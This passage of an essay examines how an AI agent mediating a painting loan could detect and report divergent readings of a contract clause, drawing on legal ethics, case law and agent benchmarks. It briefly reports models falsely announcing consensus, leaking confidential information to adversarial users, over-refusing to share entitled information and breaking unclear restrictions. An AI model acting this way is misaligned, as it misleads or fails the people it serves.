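So far the agent has worked for both parties, but many AI agents will represent only one. Suppose the collector has its own agent, which learns from the museum's letters the day before signing that the museum thinks the clause rules out tours. The agent should tell the collector, who can't instruct it properly without knowing this. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that the law of agency could serve as a model for AI systems, and note that it sometimes obliges agents to seek clarification from the people they represent.

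It is harder to decide whether the agent should also tell the museum. Lawyers face a related problem when they notice that the other side's lawyer has made a drafting error. Grossman and Boltz's *Correcting Errors* compares three American answers, and the Queensland Law Society's *Taking unfair advantage of drafting errors* explains an Australian rule.

| Guidance | Situation | What the lawyer should do |
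|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association, 1986 | The final document leaves out a term that both sides had agreed | Tell the other lawyer, with no need to consult the client |
| Maryland, 1989 | The same, and neither the lawyer nor the client caused the mistake | Tell the client, and keep quiet if the client insists |
| California, 2013 | The error concerns a term the parties haven't yet agreed, and the lawyer did nothing to cause it | Nothing requires the lawyer to tell the other side |
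| Australia, 2012 | Another person's obvious error would give the client a benefit with no basis in law or fact | Ask the client for permission to correct it, and withdraw if the client refuses |

The American Bar Association reasons that the client has no decision left to make, because the parties have already agreed on the term and only the written document is wrong. Maryland's committee gave more weight to confidentiality. In Australia, a solicitor who withdraws still owes the former client a duty of confidentiality, so the other side may never learn of the error. According to Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Need Not Alert Opposing Counsel To Error* (2013), a California lawyer may also have to withdraw in some circumstances if the client won't let them raise the error.

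Grossman and Boltz side with the American Bar Association. They argue that if all that remains is to write down what the parties agreed, a lawyer who lets the other side sign a faulty document is close to deceiving them. They also argue that the lawyer should resist a client who asks for silence.

This argument doesn't extend easily to the loan, because it depends on an earlier agreement that the document has recorded wrongly. If the collector and the museum attached different meanings to "public display", they had no earlier agreement for the agent to restore. A lawyer in that position is closer to the Californian case, in which the duty to speak is weakest. The lawyer may also not know which case applies. The question in the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Docket No. 1989-44* (1989) concerned terms that the enquiring lawyer *believed* the parties had agreed, and people often overestimate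 how far others share their understanding.

The duty is stricter for lawyers who helped to cause the problem. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002* treats silence differently if a lawyer has changed the wording in a way that amounts to deceit or active concealment. Grossman and Boltz explain that even a lawyer who changes an important term and accidentally fails to point it out must tell the other side after realising the mistake. An AI agent that rewrites whole contracts in seconds could easily make such a change, so it would need to mark every alteration.

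### What silence does to the agent's client

The professional rules may let the collector's agent keep quiet before signing, but silence probably won't entitle the collector to a tour. If the agent tells the collector about the misunderstanding and the collector signs without telling the museum, the collector is the only party who knows of it, so the museum's meaning prevails under § 201(2) of the Restatement.

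The collector might try to avoid this by telling the agent not to report the other side's misreadings. With a human agent this would often fail, because the law commonly treats a person as knowing what their agent learns in the course of its work. Whether courts will apply that rule to software is unsettled, and Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems don't currently count as legal actors. But § 201(2) also covers what a party had *reason to know*, and a court could well decide that the collector had reason to know what was in its own agent's log. The log would also be awkward evidence if the museum's lawyers obtained it.

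Section 201(2) depends on what the parties knew when they made the agreement. If the collector's agent first notices the museum's misreading in the second year, that discovery can't change what the clause meant at signing. But the collector still has to perform the contract in good faith, which can limit what information it may withhold.

The Seventh Circuit, an American federal appeals court, dealt with a silence of this kind in *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1994). A pension trust had bought properties from the retailer J.C. Penney and leased them back. Paragraph 34 of the lease allowed the tenant to ask the trust to finance improvements. If the two couldn't agree on terms, the tenant could buy the property at a price set by a formula. By 1988 a partnership called Market Street had taken over the lease of a shopping centre. The trust offered to sell the centre for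 at least $3 million, while the formula price was apparently about $1.1 million.

William Orenstein, the partnership's general partner, asked the trust to finance a $2 million addition. The trust routinely turned down projects worth less than $10 million, and it rejected his request with a form letter. Orenstein realised that the trust had overlooked paragraph 34. He wrote back that he was sorry and was talking to other lenders, but didn't mention the paragraph. Five weeks later, the partnership announced that it was buying the property at the formula price.

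The trial judge found that Orenstein had breached his duty of good faith, and the appeal court agreed and refused to order the sale. It relied on Judge Posner's opinion from an earlier stage of the case, which held that a party may not take "deliberate advantage of an oversight by your contract partner concerning his rights". The partnership lost because of what Orenstein knew and intended. The judges also explained that he didn't need to cite paragraph 34 by number and could have just said that the partnership meant to buy at the lower price if the trust refused the loan. By the same reasoning, the collector's agent could avoid most of this danger by telling the museum that the collector plans a tour.

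Canadian law doesn't impose a general duty to correct the other side either. In *Callow v. Zollinger*, a contractor cleared snow from condominium buildings in Ottawa under a two-year contract. The managers had decided to end the contract early but led him to think it would probably be renewed. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rules on the scope of the duty* (2020) reports the court's holding that a party breaches the duty of honest performance if it deliberately stays silent about a mistake that it knows its own misleading conduct caused. Torys' *O Come, All Ye (Good) Faithful (in Contract)* (2020) adds that half-truths and omissions can mislead as much as lies. But Mondaq's *CM Callow Inc v Zollinger* quotes the court's warning that a wider duty to speak up could give the other side an "unbargained-for benefit".

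Whether the collector's agent should correct the museum's mistake depends largely on what the agent has already written. If it has never discussed where the painting will hang, the collector may be free to leave the mistake alone until they want to send the painting on tour. But if the agent has sent a letter about how much the schools will enjoy the painting "for the next five years" while the collector was booking galleries elsewhere, the agent has helped cause the mistake and should correct it.

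### When the AI works for both sides, or for neither

Kolt and colleagues describe proposals for AI systems that would act strictly in their users' best interests. An agent that serves both parties can't settle the matter that way, because its two users have opposed interests regarding the tour, and whatever it keeps from one may help the other. Its safest course is to treat them alike and tell both about the divergence.

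Mediators represent neither side, and they have worked out rules for that role. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, start from self-determination, which means that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The museum can hardly make an informed choice about a tour if it wrongly thinks the collector shares its reading. The standards also forbid mediators to knowingly misrepresent a material fact.

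Mediators have to be more truthful than lawyers who represent a client. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) discusses an October 2025 American Bar Association opinion that explains why. A client's lawyer may say "this is our final offer" when it isn't, because people expect negotiators to exaggerate. They are likely to believe the same statement from a mediator, who is supposed to be neutral. A mediator may still pass on what one side has said, as long as it is clear who said it and the mediator doesn't vouch for anything they know to be false.

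If the collector writes that "we both always understood that tours were allowed", a neutral agent could therefore forward this as the collector's claim. But it couldn't add that the file supports the claim if it knew the museum had understood the opposite. Under the opinion, a lawyer-mediator also shouldn't tell a party that a proposed settlement is in its best interest, because the party might mistake the mediator for its own lawyer. Waldman finds this restriction uncomfortable, partly because the mediator may still give the party truthful information that makes the answer obvious.

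Confidentiality can prevent the agent from reporting a divergence. Under the mediators' standards, a mediator can't pass on information from a private session, "directly or indirectly", without the consent of the party that disclosed it. Suppose the museum's director tells the agent in private that he never imagined the painting leaving the building. Under the same rule, the agent can't report this to the collector. Even suddenly asking the collector what "display" means might reveal what the director said. The agent can ask the director for permission, and if he refuses, it must at least avoid telling the collector that the parties agree. It would be better for both parties to accept at the start that the agent will share anything either of them says about what the contract means.

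### Between reporting and choosing

Instead of making a full report or silently choosing a reading, the agent can often do what both readings allow. If the collector wants the tour to start in September, both readings allow the painting to hang in the museum until then, and the agent can arrange school visits for June without choosing between them. It could also commission a report on whether the canvas is fit to travel, which both parties would want to see before agreeing to a tour. This approach stops working in September, because keeping the painting on the wall then gives the museum what it wants.

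The agent could also make a choice that the parties can reverse, and tell them about it. It might ask the galleries to hold their dates provisionally, with a right to cancel until July, and write to both parties that it has done this without taking a view on the clause. Telling them gives either party time to object. In an emergency such as the leaking ceiling, the agent would move the painting first and write to the parties the next morning.

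The agent has to check that a choice is reversible for both sides. If it refuses the tour for now, the galleries may give their dates to another exhibition, and the collector can't get them back. If it sends the painting away for now, the pupils miss a term with it that they can't get back even if the painting returns. The agent should also describe each choice narrowly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to judges who decide only the dispute in front of them so that larger questions stay open. For the loan, the agent could write "moved to the east gallery during roof repairs, no view taken on touring".

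If a choice can't be both timely and reversible, the agent can refer the point to someone the parties have agreed on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for moderating online content, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. Here the point would go back to the collector and the museum. In case they can't agree, the contract might name a conservator to decide questions about safety and an arbitrator to decide everything else.

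An agent that began by carrying messages between the collector and the museum needs their consent before it starts deciding what their contract means. The mediators' standards set the same requirement for mediators, who may recommend arbitration but must explain what would change and get the parties' consent before taking on another role in the same dispute.

Referral takes time and money, so it makes little sense for a weekend in a neighbouring town. For a six-month tour it may be worth the fee, provided the answer arrives before the galleries' deadline in July. If the contract names nobody, the agent can propose an arbitrator, but both parties have to accept. If the museum refuses because delay suits it, the agent should tell the collector while there is still time to go to court before the dates are lost.

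## How an AI can detect a divergence and put it to the parties

The agent will learn more by asking the collector and the museum about particular cases than by asking what "on public display" means. Both might say it means "where people can see it" and still disagree about the tour.

### Four test cases for the loan

The agent could proceed in six steps:

1. Interview each party separately, asking how it understood the clause when it signed and, as a separate question, what it wanted from the loan.
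2. List the readings that come out of the interviews, and write cases on which those readings give different answers.
3. Put the same cases to both parties in the same order. For each case, a party can answer that the clause allowed it, that the clause forbade it, or that it had never considered the matter.
4. Sort the cases into those with the same answer, those with different answers and those with no answer.
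5. Report the differences to both parties in the same words.
6. Offer them an amendment, a person to decide, or a default.

Suppose the collector says the painting may hang anywhere the public can see it, while the museum says it must stay in the museum's building. The agent picks four cases on which these readings conflict, and leaves out cases such as the museum's entrance hall, which both allow. Under the collector's reading, the painting may be shown for a weekend in a neighbouring town or go on a six-month tour, but it may not spend a month in a museum classroom that only school groups can enter, or two months in the museum's own conservation studio. Under the museum's reading, the first two are forbidden and the last two are allowed.

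| Test case | Collector's answer | Museum's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weekend in a neighbouring town | Allowed | Allowed | Same answer, different aims |
| A six-month tour | Allowed | Forbidden | Different answers |
| A month in the classroom | Forbidden | Allowed | Different answers |
| Two months in the studio | Never considered | Never considered | No answer |

The parties agree about the weekend, so the agent has no disagreement to report, even though their aims differ. The collector likes the extra visitors, and the museum likes reaching schools in the next town.

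The museum's answer also shows that it described its own reading badly. It accepts that the painting can leave the building, so it probably objects to the tour's length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish terms with several separate meanings from terms with one meaning and an unclear boundary, and the museum's "kept" now looks like the second kind. The agent can look for the boundary by asking about an absence halfway between a weekend and six months, then halving the remaining gap with each further question. Three questions would narrow the gap to about three weeks, and the museum's view was probably never more exact than that.

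The parties understood the tour and the classroom differently, and the studio is an unsettled point. If only one party had considered a case, the two had no common understanding of it, but the agent should record that one side had a view. It should also keep questions about the past separate from questions about the present. The museum may be happy to send the painting to the studio now, but that doesn't show what it understood when it signed.

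### Reporting the difference and offering a way out

For the tour, the agent could write: "The collector understood the clause to allow a six-month tour. The museum understood it to forbid one." Before sharing this with both parties, the agent should show each party the sentence about that party and correct any mistakes. It shouldn't add that one reading is more natural, or that the museum has "refused" something, since the museum has only answered a question.

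The agent can then draft an amendment. Each party wants a use of the painting that the other opposes, so they could trade, perhaps by letting the painting travel for eight weeks outside term and letting the museum use it in the classroom for a month. The parties could instead refer the unresolved cases to somebody they both accept, or adopt a default until they agree. If they adopt a default, the agent should say which party it favours. The record should list whatever they choose as a new agreement, with its date.

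An amendment can be unclear too. "Outside term", for example, might mean the school holidays in the museum's town or in the cities on the tour, so the agent should put the four cases to both parties again under the new wording.

### Getting a model to list more than one reading

The agent needs candidate readings before it can write test cases, and some may not come up in the interviews. Language models tend to settle on one reading, but developers can train them to give several. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to answer an ambiguous request with up to five answers, each paired with the interpretation behind it. Asked for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", such a model should write one database query that applies the budget to both kinds of film and another that applies it only to the thrillers.

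The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For an ambiguous request, the score was the share of valid answers the model found. A model that found two out of three scored two-thirds, even if it added a wrong one. For a clear request, the score was the share of the model's answers that were right, so one right answer among three scored one-third. Nobody had to write out the interpretations, because the training data needed only lists of valid answers, which researchers can collect from people who answered the same question differently.

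The table shows how often a model found every valid answer to an ambiguous question.

| Test | Same model, instructions only | Model about 60 times larger, instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 45.5% | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Database queries | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| A second set of database queries, not used in training | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

Human judges also found that about nine in ten of the stated interpretations fitted the answers beside them. But the trained model often treated clear questions as ambiguous. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers matched the correct one. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one. For the loan, this depends on what the agent does with the extra readings. If it uses a spurious reading to write a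 test case, little harm is done, because the collector and the museum will probably give the same answer. Reporting that reading as a disagreement without asking them does more harm.

### Simulating readers who know different things

Another approach is to simulate the readers. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) applies this to software requirements, the documents that tell developers what a system must do. One of its examples is a requirement for "real-time" data on server performance. A system administrator might expect an update every minute, a software engineer every few milliseconds, and a manager once a day.

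In their system, a language model picks out terms that might be unclear and writes a question about each. If the document answers the questions, the system treats the requirement as clear. Otherwise, it looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia pages, which represent a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For one of the two documents, these collections held 99, 5,385 and 31,774 pages. The system takes the three most relevant passages from each collection and compares every combination of one passage per reader. If the passages aren't similar enough in any combination, it flags the requirement as ambiguous.

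Nair and Anish tested four small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on documents from two American transport projects. Experts had marked 76 of the 288 requirements as ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini did best, with a recall of about 0.75 averaged over the ambiguous and the clear requirements, compared with 0.5 for giving every requirement the same label.

The system flagged trivial points, such as the meaning of "cached", and missed real ambiguities when the passages for all three readers were vague in the same way. The experts had seen interpretations written by GPT-4 before they labelled the requirements, which may have influenced their judgement. The researchers accept that a larger set of Wikipedia pages is a rough substitute for expertise.

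Nair and Anish also had the models rewrite the ambiguous requirements. One requirement was for a traffic-data system to calculate "measures of effectiveness", and a model rewrote this to specify measures of daylight in lux. The example supports Nair and Anish's view that a human analyst should check every rewrite, because a system that is fairly good at noticing an unclear term can still be bad at guessing what its author meant.

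These simulated readers differ only in what they know. The collector and the museum also want different things, and a simulation based on encyclopaedia pages wouldn't show how that affects their reading of the clause.

### How often agents ask

An agent also has to notice that it should ask, and current agents seldom do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, background information or restrictions of each ambiguous or missing. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools), with 20,160 runs in total.

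| What was unclear | Asked when it was ambiguous | Asked when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Background information | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The last row matters most for the loan, because the display clause restricts what anyone may do with the painting. When the restrictions were ambiguous, the agents finished the task in 72.3% of runs but broke the intended restrictions in more than half. An unclear goal often stops an agent from finishing, which may prompt it to ask. An agent can still finish when a restriction is unclear, so it might book the lorry without noticing that it needed to ask about the display clause.

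The rates also depended on the harness. In one harness, agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Whoever sets up the loan's agent can therefore influence how often it asks without changing the model.

Training can also help. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a method that led an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of cases.

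Asking more often isn't enough. In *LHAW* (2026), a model that graded agents' questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models had asked for too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault was putting several questions into one. If an agent asked whether the painting could "travel and be photographed", the answer "yes" would be ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask software users only relevant questions that they could answer. It did as well as GPT-5 on coding tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

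### What changes with two parties

Most of this research assumes one user who knows what they want. Huang and colleagues, for example, scored every run against a single complete version of the task. Assuming that an answer restores the complete instructions, they estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised success on tasks with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%. The loan has no complete version to restore. If the agent asks only the collector about touring, it will get a clear, sincere answer and may wrongly conclude that the ambiguity is resolved.

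A single user can also immediately settle a point they never considered, because the task is theirs, but the collector can't settle it for the museum. So an agent trained to ask one good question and then proceed would have learned the wrong habit for this job. It has to ask both parties the question, compare their answers, and hold off if they conflict.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models with several users at once. They point out that developers usually train models on conversations with one user. The chat interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into one user's turn and label who had written what.

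Conflict between users made most models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the right instructions 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. These conflicts had correct answers because some users outranked others, as when a chief executive halts a project that an engineer wants to continue, but the collector doesn't outrank the museum. In the formal model, an agent maximises a weighted sum of its users' interests, Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ, within the rules it has to follow. Somebody outside the model sets the weights, which for the loan would mean deciding the dispute.

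Their test on arranging meetings is closer to the loan, because the users had equal weight and the agent had to find out what each could accept. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. Its success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0% when users revealed only some of their constraints at first. An older model, Llama-3-70B, sometimes announced a consensus although one participant had said the time was impossible. An agent that did this with the loan would report a common understanding after the museum had told it there was none. Another model simulated these users, and the success rates depended partly on which model the researchers used for this.

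### Checking each side's account

Mediators often speak to each side before bringing them together, and AI systems have begun to do the same. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes one that talks to users before mediation, infers their preferences and writes a summary for a human to review. In the scenario tested, its estimates of people's preferences had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators. This result is encouraging for the interviews in the first step, though the agent should still ask the collector to confirm any aim it infers.

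*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator. The AI was better than the novices at reducing negative emotion and sent more messages suggesting trade-offs. The evidence that it helped people reach better joint outcomes was weaker and only marginally significant. An agent that also tends to suggest trade-offs might propose the trade between the tour and the classroom without prompting.

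Arbitration already has a formal version of the checking step. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued entirely on paper, which both sides must agree to use. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties check that the system has summarised their submissions accurately before it drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator revises and issues the award. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel an arbitrator hasn't properly understood their evidence or arguments, and that this review helps to show whether the AI has.

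The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the Association's early tests suggested savings of about 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures don't measure how often the review catches a misunderstanding. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) adds that the Association considers the tool unsuitable, at least for now, for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts, which may well include a dispute about what two people understood over lunch.

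Both parties can confirm a summary while understanding it differently. If the agent writes, "The parties agreed that the painting would remain on public display," the collector and the museum could each approve the sentence with their own reading in mind, and the agent would have two confirmations of an agreement that doesn't exist. The summary should therefore give each party's answers to the test cases instead of repeating the disputed words.

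### Where the procedure can go wrong

The agent can have a model play the collector and the museum to suggest test cases, but the answers have to come from the real parties. Using simulated answers might save time, but both sets would come from the same model and might reflect the same idea of a normal loan, so the agent could miss a real difference between the parties. The agent can also ask each party for a case that worries them, which may bring up something the model wouldn't have thought of.

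Once the collector has asked for a tour, both parties know which answers help them, so the agent can check their answers by reversing who benefits. It could ask whether the clause would let the museum send the painting to a partner gallery abroad for six months. If the collector says that a tour counts as public display but sending it to the gallery doesn't, the answer may depend on who benefits rather than on what the clause means. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the collector might sincerely think that only an owner may decide where a painting travels. In that case, the agent has found a reading that the first interview missed.

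Collecting the answers on signing day and keeping a dated copy would largely avoid this problem, but the museum might still suspect that the collector reads the clause differently and say nothing, for fear of losing the painting. The agent could ask each party to predict the other's answers. However, under § 201(2) of the Restatement, an accurate prediction could later count against whoever made it, so a well-advised museum might decline to guess.

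Test cases can also start quarrels about things that would never have happened. Suppose the agent asks about unlikely events and the parties disagree about ten of them, each with a 1% chance of happening during the loan. The chance that none of the ten happens is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the agent would probably have started ten arguments that didn't matter. It should ask only about cases that are fairly likely or very costly.

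Finally, the AI may leak private answers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, where some users tried to trick the model, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting confidential information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. An agent that cautious might refuse to tell the museum how the collector reads the clause, even if both had agreed to share their readings.

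To limit the damage, the parties could share their answers to the test cases but keep their aims private, since the museum could demand a higher fee if it knew that the collector hoped to sell the painting after the tour. The agent can also keep the interviews separate. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a design in which each user has a private store of information and the information available to the agent depends on which user it is serving. For the loan, the model that talks to the collector needn't have access to the museum's interview, because an ordinary program can compare the two parties' lists of "allowed" and "forbidden" answers.

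A test case can still reveal what one party said in private, such as the museum's plans for the classroom. The agent could hide the source by mixing such cases with standard ones it would raise for any painting loan, but each extra case is one more thing the parties might disagree about.
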